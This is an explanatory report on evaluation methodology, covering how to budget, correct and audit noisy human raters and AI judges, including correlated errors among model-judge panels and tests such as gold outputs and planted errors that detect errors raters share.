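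Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.2 between raters in the same session but only 0.05 between raters in different sessions. Ten raters in one session are then worth 3.6 independent raters, while ten raters in separate sessions are worth 6.9 at the same price per judgment. Using separate sessions also raises the limit that adding more raters can approach, from 5 independent raters to 20. The 0.05 correlation that remains across sessions is the better estimate of how much the pool's shared errors vary between outputs, though some of it may come from conditions that never change, such as a rating page with the same fault every day.

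A team can check for session effects without gold outputs by having the same outputs rated in two sessions and comparing the average scores. If the averages differ by more than the raters' ordinary noise would explain, that suggests something about the sessions affected the scores. Comparing sessions can't reveal that an answer is misleading, because raters in both sessions would overrate it equally.

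### Projecting precision for other designs

So far this section has covered how to get the right judgment of one output. A team evaluating a model usually wants the model's average score over many outputs, so it also has to choose how many outputs to include and how many people should share the work of rating them.

Generalizability theory has a tool for this called a decision study. It takes the variance components from a noise audit and projects the precision of designs that nobody has run yet. Suppose N outputs receive n judgments each, and R raters share the judgments equally. Then

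squared standard error = variance between outputs / N + level noise² / R + pattern and occasion noise² / (N × n)

The twelve scores gave estimates of 6.22, 0.67 and 1.33 for the three components. With these, a team can compare three ways to spend 300 judgments:

| Design | From outputs | From level noise | From pattern and occasion noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters score all 100 outputs | 0.062 | 0.222 | 0.004 | 0.54 points |
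| 30 raters score 10 outputs each; 100 outputs, three judgments each | 0.062 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.30 points |
| 30 raters score 10 outputs each; 300 outputs, one judgment each | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.22 points |

The permanent panel of three does worst because its members' severity affects every score. If they scored 1,000 outputs instead of 100, they would make ten times as many judgments, but the standard error would fall only from 0.54 to 0.48. Spreading the original 300 judgments over 30 people reduces the error much more, and having each person score outputs that nobody else has scored reduces it further.

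If the team wants to compare two models and has the same people score both, level noise mostly cancels, and a small panel is much less of a problem. The standard error does not include shared error in any of these designs.

Messing warns against leaving a component out of this calculation. The usual confidence interval covers only the sampling of outputs, so it narrows as the team adds outputs, while the variance it omits stays the same. More data therefore makes the interval more misleading. In one of Messing's tests, which used AI judges, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 49 percent of the time.

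### One label each on more outputs

The last row of the table suggests that a second opinion on the same output is often a poor use of money. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a version of this for the common task of finding out which of two classifiers is more accurate. A classifier here is any system that gives a yes-or-no answer, such as a harm filter or a reward model that picks the better of two responses.

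In their setup, a team has a fixed budget of labels for comparing two classifiers. It can buy one label for each of many test items, or take a majority vote of three, five or more labels on proportionally fewer items. Each labeler is right with probability q, which is above one half. The classifier that agrees with more of the test labels is judged better.

Suppose the better classifier is more accurate by 10 points and each label is correct with probability q = 0.75. Wrong labels multiply the visible gap between the classifiers by 2q − 1, reducing it to 5 points. A majority of three labelers is right 84 percent of the time, so with three labels per item the visible gap is 6.9 points, or 1.375 times as large. But the same number of labels then covers a third as many items, so chance moves the gap by √3, or about 1.73, times as much, which outweighs the gain from the larger gap.

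A majority of three enlarges the visible gap by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5 and so never makes up for the 1.73. This comparison suggests that one label per item is better but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't give the exact chance of picking the right classifier. Dorner and Hardt prove it for large budgets with Cramér's theorem, a tool for calculating the probability of rare events. For smaller budgets, they checked more than four billion combinations of values by computer, and one label per item was always better.

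The paper lists several exceptions. Repeated labels make sense if finding new items is expensive, or if the team needs each classifier's exact accuracy and not just which one is better. The result can also fail if label errors are more common on items where the better classifier is right, which could happen if the worse one was trained on part of the test set and learned the label errors there.

Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one that a majority of the whole crowd would choose, so their method finds the classifier that agrees best with the crowd. This matters for oversight because if most of the crowd prefers a polished wrong answer, a classifier that shares this preference counts as better by that definition, however the team divides its budget. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels on a small sample, using the disagreements to improve the instructions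 and the choice of labelers, and only then moving to single labels, with the aim that the remaining errors be "truly noisy rather than biased". Repeated labels can uncover confusing instructions, but they can't confirm that the remaining errors are unbiased.

### When the spread of opinion is the target

Single labels are much less useful for measuring the range of views in a population, since one person's answer reveals little about how 100 people would split. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a budget in both situations. They built a simulator and fitted it to five sets of human labels, including DICES and two sets of judgments about toxic or offensive comments.

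The simulator generates labels from imaginary raters and answers from two imaginary models. Model A answers exactly as the human population does. Model B does the same, but with random noise added. Because A is better by construction, the researchers can check how reliably a given design detects the difference. They tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy is how often a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation is the distance between the full spread of the model's answers and the full spread of human ones. In an example based on the toxicity data with a budget of 2,500 ratings, the two measures called for very different designs:

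| Raters per comment | Comments | Runs in which the better model won on accuracy | Runs in which it won on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

For accuracy, adding raters per comment only made results worse, in line with Dorner and Hardt's result. Some of the drop probably comes from ties, which are common with only ten comments. For total variation, the smallest and largest numbers of raters per comment worked well, but intermediate numbers did not.

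The researchers also looked for the smallest total number of ratings needed to detect the better model at the usual level of statistical significance, when noise made up 30 percent of Model B's behavior. For total variation, 250 to 1,000 ratings were enough, with 40 to 240 raters per item. For accuracy, the total was 250 to 2,500 ratings, and one or two raters per item were best on four of the five datasets.

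In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the work, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that teams often need more than 10. This is fair advice for measuring the spread of opinion, but it is too strong as a general rule, because they also recommend more items over more raters when the goal is to match the majority vote.

The results for small budgets may also not hold for real models. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 140 raters per item covers only about seven items, and the most extreme case, 250 ratings with 240 raters per item, covers just one. This works in the simulator because Model B's noise affects every item, so any few items will reveal it. A real model may be fine on most topics and dangerous on a few, and a test with seven conversations would probably miss the dangerous ones.

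The simulator also takes as many answers from each model as there are raters, so some of the benefit of a large panel may come from sampling the models more often, which in practice costs far less than hiring more raters. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of model error or test their recommendations on newly collected data.

### Keeping track of who rated what

Another weakness of the simulator is that it treats every label as coming from a new person. Real raters judge many items, and a severe rater is severe on all of them. In their follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues replaced the simulated raters with repeated random draws from real ones. DICES suits this well because, in one part of it, every rater judged every conversation.

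They compared two ways of drawing raters. The first draws new raters for each conversation, as if nobody ever judged more than one. The second keeps the same panel for every conversation, so each rater's habits carry over. As before, they set up Model B to be worse.

For mean absolute error, a measure of distance between the two spreads of answers, the best number of raters per conversation moved from 40 to 100 once the researchers kept the panel fixed. The budget was 1,000 ratings in both cases, so the best design went from 25 conversations to 10. One hundred was also the largest panel they tried, so the true optimum could be higher. For accuracy, the best number stayed at 40, with a budget of 5,000 ratings, but the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. (The p-value is the chance of seeing such a large difference if the models were equally good, and 0.05 is the usual cutoff.)

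The increase from 40 to 100 raters follows from the level noise term in the decision study. When the same raters judge every conversation, only adding raters, not conversations, averages out differences in their severity.

Tracking raters mattered more when the difference between the models was smaller. When the researchers altered 20 percent of Model B's responses instead of 30 percent, accuracy no longer detected the better model with any number of ratings up to 50,000. With new raters for each conversation, 25,000 ratings had been enough. A team that ignores which rater gave each rating could easily believe its test is sensitive enough when it isn't.

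The exact numbers are still not safe to copy. For accuracy on DICES, the original simulator recommended one rater per conversation and 1,000 ratings. The follow-up recommended 40 raters per conversation and 5,000 ratings, even when it drew new raters for every conversation. The data and the researchers were the same, so the difference must come from how the two studies simulated raters and model errors. On the toxicity comments, where groups of raters each judged a batch of 20, one rater per comment remained best for accuracy, but keeping track of the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

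### When every verdict counts

Using fewer raters per output to cover more outputs only works if the outputs are a sample from a larger set. When a reviewer has to approve a coding agent's command, judging other commands can't make up for a wrong decision. Each decision then needs enough raters of its own, which can get expensive.

Asking for a third opinion only when the first two disagree reduces the number of judgments needed. Dorner and Hardt mention this as a strategy that could make repeated labels more competitive. The result is always the same as a majority vote of three, because the third vote can't change the outcome once two people agree. If each rater is right 70 percent of the time, the first two agree on 58 percent of outputs, so each output needs an average of 2.42 judgments instead of 3.

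However, early agreement does not protect against a shared error. On outputs where 84 percent of raters prefer the polished but worse answer, the first two raters agree 73 percent of the time, and when they agree, both are wrong about 96 percent of the time.

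## Reducing noise without adding raters

Preventing noise is often cheaper than adding raters to average it out. Kahneman and his co-authors call the habits that prevent it "decision hygiene" because, like handwashing, they prevent errors without anyone having to know which ones.

Different habits reduce different kinds of noise, so a team should do its audit before choosing among them. In the wider pool behind the twelve scores, level noise² was 0.67, while pattern and occasion noise² totaled 1.33. Making every rater equally strict would remove the level noise, a third of the total noise², but rest breaks would not reduce it.

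| Kind of noise | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Level | Example answers with agreed scores; comparisons instead of scores; adjusting for each rater's severity |
| Pattern | A detailed rubric; separate scores for separate qualities |
| Occasion | Breaks; scoring the same output twice; a different random order for each rater |

### Putting raters on the same scale

Raters who hold the same opinion of an answer can still give it different scores. In a 1998 study of punitive damages, Kahneman, Sunstein and David Schkade found that people acting as jurors largely agreed on how outrageous a company's conduct was but awarded very different sums, having no reference point for a moderate award. A ten-point scale has a milder version of this problem. The usual remedy is to show every rater the same anchors, which are real answers with agreed scores. Those scores need to be set carefully, because an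 anchor scored 2 points too high will raise everyone's ratings.

A rater who only picks the better of two answers doesn't need a rating scale. If two different raters each score one of the answers, the gap between the scores contains both raters' noise, with a variance of 2 × (0.67 + 1.33) = 4 in this pool. If one rater judges both answers, that rater's severity cancels out and the variance falls to 2 × 1.33 = 2.67. This reduction would be close to zero in a pool whose raters are equally strict but have different tastes.

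Raters can disagree even when they compare answers instead of scoring them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between people in 20 datasets, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was 0.28 for a set of comparisons between AI-written texts and only 0.01 to 0.12 for four sets of comparisons involving images, video or speech. When people gave scores, alpha reached 0.60 for the quality of summaries but was only 0.05 for synthetic speech. What people judge seems to affect agreement at least as much as whether they compare or score. A comparison also doesn't show whether the better answer is good enough, so decisions about safety or release still need an absolute standard.

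### Estimating severity and subtracting it

A team can also correct the scores afterwards. The simplest method is to subtract each rater's average, which works if the team assigned outputs to raters at random. Testing organizations often use a more careful method, the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as a formula for the odds that a rater gives a score of k instead of k − 1:

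log(odds) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Each output has a quality, each criterion has a difficulty (high marks may be harder to get for coverage than for coherence), and each rater has a severity. The threshold is how hard a given rater finds the step from a rating of k − 1 to k.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1 and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. A rater with a severity of 0 then has odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, of giving a 5 instead of a 4, while a rater with a severity of 1 has even odds. A 4 from the stricter rater may indicate the same quality as a 5 from the less strict one. Software finds the qualities and severities that best fit all the scores together, provided the raters' assignments overlap enough to link the raters.

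Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings from OpenAI's 2020 research on summaries. Fifteen raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, which included language models, human writers and the first three sentences of the article. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict. One of the strict raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. By raw average, the highest-scoring language model was one that OpenAI had not trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than all the other sources, including the human writers.

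There are reasons to doubt this reversal. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a strict rater gave every source lower scores, and severity should already have mostly canceled out of the ranking. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each source, because fitting the sources together did not work. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so the adjusted averages may not be comparable. The researchers call their results a proof of concept. They also use the model to find raters, such as Rater 10, who need a conversation or more training, and this less ambitious use is easier to defend.

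Like the simpler adjustment, the model can't distinguish an accurate rater, such as Rater C in the audit of twelve scores, from a strict one.

### Rubrics and separate scores

A rubric reduces pattern noise by narrowing what raters may react to. The hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues is good evidence that this can work.

Raters with much more training sometimes still agree far less. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) analyzed ratings of mathematics lessons by 63 people who had a background in the subject, had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to calibrate their scoring. On the 13 criteria, the correlation between two raters of the same lesson ranged from 0.19 to 0.47. A likely reason is that a rater can check a short post against a list of criteria, but has to weigh many moments in a lesson to judge how well a teacher explains things.

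Scoring each quality separately is meant to prevent the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. OpenAI's raters scored summaries for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The accuracy rubric capped the score at 5 if a summary contained even a small detail that wasn't in the article. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence, so the separate scores weren't clearly more reliable than the overall one.

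Scoring each quality separately also lets the team set the weights. Some of the disagreements in the TASTE study arose because researchers weighted the same qualities differently. Combining the separate scores with a fixed formula would remove that source of noise, but the team would have to choose weights it can defend.

The evidence for checking criteria one at a time is more direct for AI judges. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to judge a chatbot's answer that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. The model found a violation when it checked only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it checked a long list of rules that included this one. Almost all such inconsistencies were in the lenient direction, and they became more common as the list grew.

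### Breaks, repeats and random order

The best-known evidence for breaks is weaker than it looks. A 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings reported that the share of favorable rulings fell from about 65 percent to almost zero during each session and recovered after a break. Critics soon pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who rarely win parole, tended to come last in a session. Breaks are still worth having because they take little time, and a team can check whether its own raters contradict themselves more often late in a shift.

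Asking one person twice removes some occasion noise, but much less noise overall than asking a second person. If occasion noise² is 0.25 out of a total noise² of 2, averaging two scores from the same rater removes 0.125, while averaging scores from two raters removes 1. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this with general-knowledge questions in 2008. A second guess made immediately improved accuracy about a tenth as much as another person's guess would have, and a second guess made three weeks later improved it about a third as much.

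Repeated ratings make more sense for AI judges, which cost little to run again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) describes how AI judges can give different ratings for the same prompt.

As in a noise audit, randomizing the order of outputs for each rater keeps tiredness from affecting the same outputs for every rater, though it doesn't make any single judgment steadier. The same reasoning applies to which answer appears first in a comparison.

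### Judging before talking

Raters should record their own judgments before they hear anyone else's. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate the same quantities five times. When students could see other people's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident. The group did not become more accurate, so a manager who measured only agreement would have wrongly concluded that the estimates had improved.

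Discussion can correct a misreading or supply a missing fact, so it is worth having after raters have recorded their first judgments. The evidence that it helps is mixed. Agreement rose when Weber-Genzel's raters reread each other's reasons without names attached, but the TASTE researchers agreed no better after an hour of discussion.

A draft label from an AI has much the same effect as a colleague who speaks first. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* suggests that experts save time by correcting labels and explanations drafted by a language model. Experts will probably leave in some mistakes that they wouldn't have made themselves. If those labels are then used to test a similar model, the test will be too easy. The time saved may be worth it for training data, but the labels used to test a judge should come from people who haven't seen a draft.

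### Weighting raters by their error rates

The Rasch model adjusts for severity, but some raters are simply wrong more often than others. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rates without an answer key. For labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", it works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a provisional answer.
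2. Compare each rater with the provisional answers to estimate how often that rater flags harmful outputs and how often harmless ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each output is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose this process finds that 20 percent of outputs are harmful. Rater A flags 90 percent of the harmful ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones, while B and C each flag 60 percent and 30 percent. On one output, A raises a flag and the other two don't. The odds that it is harmful are

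(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.7) × (0.4 / 0.7) = 1.47

which is a probability of about 60 percent. The method overrules the majority because A is the better rater.

Multiplying the votes assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label. If B and C make the same mistakes, they often form the majority in step 1, so step 2 raises their estimated accuracy and lowers A's for disagreeing.

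Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods with this assumption can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. In their example, a rater prefers a longer but incorrect answer, and reviewers who also like long answers confirm the choice. Suppose the method assumes that reviewers confirm 80 percent of correct labels and 30 percent of wrong ones. Five confirmations then raise the probability that the label is correct from 50 percent to above 99 percent. But if length misleads every reviewer, they would confirm the label whether or not it was correct, so the five confirmations provide no evidence.

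### Agreement on the wrong thing

Rubrics have a similar weakness, because a team can write one that is easy to apply consistently but rewards the wrong quality. Suppose an answer deserves a 4 and cites several sources that don't exist. The old instructions asked raters to judge overall quality. A new rubric awards points for each source cited, and raters don't check the sources, so the answer earns points for sources that don't exist.

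| | Five scores | Average | Noise² | Shared error² | Error of one rater | Error of a new panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 5 | 5.2 | 1 | 6.2 | 2.04 |
| New rubric | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 0.4 | 9 | 9.4 | 9.08 |

(As before, the five scores stand in for a large pool, and errors are expected squared errors.)

Noise² falls by 92 percent, so a dashboard that tracks only agreement would show a large improvement. But a single rater's error rises by half, and a panel's error more than quadruples. The panel's error grows more because averaging was already removing most of the noise. With five raters per output, a rubric reduces the panel's error only if it cuts noise² by more than five times the amount it adds to shared error².

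Filtering out raters who disagree with the majority can do the same damage, and so can changes that cut false alarms. MagicSchool uses AI judges to monitor its AI products, which serve millions of teachers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6 percent of the judges' flags pointed to real failures. The company then began flagging an output only if it failed every one of several repeated runs, chose the judge model separately for each check, and softened the rubrics. False flags fell by 99 percent, and 49 percent of the remaining flags pointed to real failures.

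The company tested the new setup on a set of artificial, egregious failures, and the setup caught them all. Many teams skip this sensible precaution. But softer rubrics also change which moderately bad outputs pass, and this test can't measure how many now do.

### Panels of AI judges

Replacing all the raters with one AI judge removes differences between raters. But the judge's errors then affect every output it scores, so many teams use several models and hope the models' errors cancel out.

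AI judges mostly don't make independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three language-reasoning datasets, in which 100 people had labeled every item. When the majority label was counted as correct, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.33 to 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of raters, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, and to 2.0 on a separate test of preferences between AI answers.

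On the first dataset, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items and the best single model on 71.8 percent. On the other two datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though Kohli needed the correct labels to know which model was best. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors. The Dawid-Skene method did worse than a simple majority on one dataset (70.7 percent) and slightly better on another.

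Kohli also estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes and suggests that the shortage of independent votes is specific to AI judges, but the human figure can't support that. It comes from drawing ten labels at random from the 100 that people gave to each item, as if all the raters were interchangeable. The majority of the same 100 people also defines the correct label, so if most of them misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading is counted as correct. The human figure therefore measures how people vary around their own majority, while the AI figure includes every case in which the models jointly depart from that majority.

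Adding many more model judges to a panel helps very little. Li and colleagues also measured how closely a panel of 32 models reproduced the full spread of human labels on the same three datasets. By that measure, the 32 models were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people, and the researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would reach only 2.4 to 4.0.

Changing the panel's membership helped more. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with weaker models that made different mistakes. This increased the diversity of the panel's errors by 25 to 56 percent and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose the replacements from thousands of possible panels, so some of the small gain in accuracy may be luck.

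An effective number of votes is not a measure of accuracy, which is clearest in results from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They compared panels on 400 preference pairs from RewardBench, a test for reward models, and on 300 pairs about safety:

| Panel | Judges | Effective votes (RewardBench) | Majority correct (RewardBench) | Majority correct (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
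| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 3.75 | 60.3% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

(Tied votes count as wrong, which lowers the first panel's score in particular.)

On RewardBench, three strong judges did far better than ten weak ones, even though the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes and the ten to 3.75. The strong judges came from three companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their agreement adds little to a single judge's verdict. The mixed panel did best on the safety pairs, where even the strong models were often wrong.

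The measured correlation can also be misleading. In an artificial test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias already favored the worse answer. The ten judges then appeared to be worth 6.0 votes instead of 3.4, even though more of their majority verdicts were wrong.

More sophisticated ways of weighting judges' votes have so far achieved little. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, but judges can also agree because they are right. Hossain and colleagues instead gave less weight to judges whose errors were correlated, and this did not beat a simple majority vote on any of eight factuality datasets.

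### Testing whether an AI judge can replace a person

A team can also test whether an AI judge is at least as good as one more human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to do this with at least three raters and 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks, for each example, whether the AI or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. The AI passes if, with some allowance for its lower cost, it does about as well as, or better than, at least half the raters. At least one model passed on nine of the paper's ten datasets.

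Omar and colleagues extended the test to cases where different people rate different outputs. With newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, the AI passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with the best prompt for each. Results depended heavily on the task, as all the models passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. On the loneliness dataset, agreement among people was 0.90, and replacing one of three people with an AI reduced it to 0.61 at best.

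Both tests measure closeness to other people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* proves that, as a result, the ideal judge for labels always predicts the raters' majority vote. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons, each rater picks the better answer 84 percent of the time in 80 cases, but picks the polished, worse answer 84 percent of the time in the other 20.

| Judge | Correct | Agreement with a randomly chosen rater |
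|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 70% | 73% |
| AI that copies the majority | 80% | 84% |
| AI that is always right | 100% | 70% |

The perfect judge agrees with people less often than an ordinary rater does. It might still pass the test because of the allowance for cost, but it would rank below the judge that copies the crowd's mistakes. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the AI limits every test that relies on human labels.

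Hardy's study of mathematics lessons shows another way that agreement can mislead. On all 13 criteria, models trained on the human ratings correlated with a human rater better than a second human did. Yet their scores for a teacher's explanations contained no stable information about the teacher (0.00, compared with 0.15 for human raters). Hardy suggests that the models had learned speech patterns that are associated with high scores but have little to do with explaining well. GPT models from 2023 did much worse, and Hardy estimates that adding their ratings to human ones would have made the result less reliable. Those models are out of date, but a newer model can also match raters for the wrong reasons.

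In October 2026 Google published guidance on auditing AI judges. Lagonsin (2026) summarizes it as three checks in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Teams should have the judge score the same output several times to see whether its scores are stable. They should also compare its scores with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance. Finally, they should use at least two different models, preferably with separate judges for separate criteria.

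The advice on chance is well supported. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges and concluded that simple agreement systematically overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad.

The advice to use several models needs more caution. According to Lagonsin, Google suggests that consensus between models can help teams spot deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. Disagreement is a good reason to review an output, but when errors are as correlated as Kohli and Hossain found, teams can't safely skip review because the models agree. Comparison with experts also has a limit. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* tells teams to keep refining the judge's prompt until its verdicts consistently match people's. If the experts all overrate polished answers, each round of refinement will bring the judge closer to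 overrating them too.

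## Testing for errors that raters share

A team that suspects its raters of overrating polished answers can't confirm this from their votes alone, because accurate raters could have cast the same votes.

### Two worlds with the same votes

Suppose 90 raters judge whether a medical claim in a chatbot's answer is true, and 60 vote "true" while 30 vote "false". Either of two worlds could produce this split. Their numbers come from an example about state capitals in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017).

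| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is actually | true | false |
| Raters' initial belief that such a claim is true | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| Share who vote "true" when such a claim is true | 2/3 | 20/21 |
| Share who vote "true" when such a claim is false | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Votes for "true" | 60 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
| Average confidence of those voting "true" | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those voting "false" | 83% | 83% |

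In World 1, false claims rarely fool the raters, so 60 votes are good evidence that the claim is true. In World 2, the claim is false but convincing, and a true claim would have received about 86 votes. The confidence figures follow from Bayes' rule and are the same in both worlds, so weighting votes by confidence doesn't help. Every agreement statistic is the same too, and adding raters would only confirm the two-to-one split.

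Models that infer the truth from consensus, such as the Dawid-Skene method, need an assumption to choose between such worlds. In the earlier example, the method estimated that 20 percent of outputs were harmful and that Rater A flagged 90 percent of the harmful ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Swapping the labels gives a second version, in which 80 percent of outputs are harmful and A flags 5 percent of those and 90 percent of the rest. If the other raters' rates are swapped too, this version predicts every pattern of votes with the same probability as the original. The method arrives at the original version because it starts from the majority verdict. That is reasonable if raters are usually right, but they may not usually be right about polished wrong answers.

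Disagreement is a little more informative than agreement, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*. If two reviewers give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 30 of 100 outputs, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one has made 15 or more mistakes. If they agree on all 100, they could have made any number of mistakes.

Prelec's team gets further by also asking raters to predict how other people will vote. On average, raters would predict 42 percent for "true" in World 1 and 81 percent in World 2. The actual vote of 67 percent is higher than predicted in World 1 and lower in World 2, so choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted gives the right result both times. On 490 real questions about subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, this rule made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority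 vote. But it relies on a minority who know the right answer and expect to be outvoted, so it can't help when nobody in the pool has noticed that a claim is false.

### Values or mistakes?

Preference labels raise a further problem, because the correct judgment may depend on what the rater values. A rater who keeps choosing long answers may value detail, or may value accuracy and mistake length for a sign of it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases:

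behavior = planner(reward)

We can observe people's choices but not their values, and any reward function fits any record of choices when paired with a suitable planner. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves the same as someone who pursues the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it. The second description is only slightly longer, since it reverses two signs. They also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of human biases is more complex than some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and simply acts this way.

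In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. An observer could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, but would still have to assume something about how she acts on what she wants.

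Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, identify assumptions that can get around the theorem. One is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough alone, because the reversed explanation still fits. It has to be combined with either an assumption that the person is close to optimal or some tasks for which the researcher already knows what the person wants. From those tasks, the researcher can learn how the person errs and correct for the same errors elsewhere.

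They tested both combinations on simulated agents moving around a grid. Learning the agents' biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that learned them was so imprecise that an exact, slightly wrong model of behavior did better. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead models what evaluators believe the AI did. Even with such a model, the evaluators' feedback may not fully determine their values.

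Gold outputs serve the same purpose for a rating team as Shah's known tasks. A gold output is one whose correct judgment comes from a more trustworthy method than the raters. The team has to assume that raters' errors on gold outputs resemble those they make on similar ordinary work.

### Tests that bring in outside information

This section lists six kinds of test that can reveal shared errors, roughly in order of how directly they measure the errors raters make in their real work.

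| Test | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Gold outputs | Establishing the correct judgments | Outputs that nobody can check |
| Planted errors | Writing realistic errors | Errors nobody thought to plant |
| Random changes to one feature | Writing matched versions | Features nobody suspects |
| Re-judgment by experts with more time | Experts' pay | Errors the experts share with the raters |
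| Later outcomes | Waiting | Outputs that raters rejected |
| Sandwiching | Running an experiment with specialists | Tasks that specialists can't check either |

To make gold outputs, a team checks some AI outputs directly, by running a program, looking up a court case or working out a sum, then mixes them unmarked into the raters' normal work. The answer key can't come from a vote of similar raters, because their shared errors would then count as correct. The set also needs polished wrong answers and plain right ones. If all the right answers were polished and all the wrong ones plain, a rater who looked only at polish would get a perfect score.

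To plant errors, the team damages a good output in a known way. The recent examples here tested AI reviewers, but the design works for people too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A test that planted only false statements would not have revealed this weakness.

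The catch rate also depends on how obvious the planted errors are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), detection generally rose as errors became more blatant, so a tester can raise or lower the overall rate by changing the mix. The rate also doesn't cover errors that were already in the outputs, a limitation that *To Err Is Human* (2025) acknowledges in its own test, which used 90 planted errors. Because a rater who flags everything would have a perfect catch rate, the team should also include outputs without planted errors to measure false alarms.

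Planting errors can also change how carefully people look. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked more of a draft when the researchers told it that errors were more common. If real errors occur in 1 output in 200 and the team plants them in 1 in 10, raters may become more vigilant, and the test will then overstate their usual performance. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that human auditors may struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine.

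### A randomized test of confident wording

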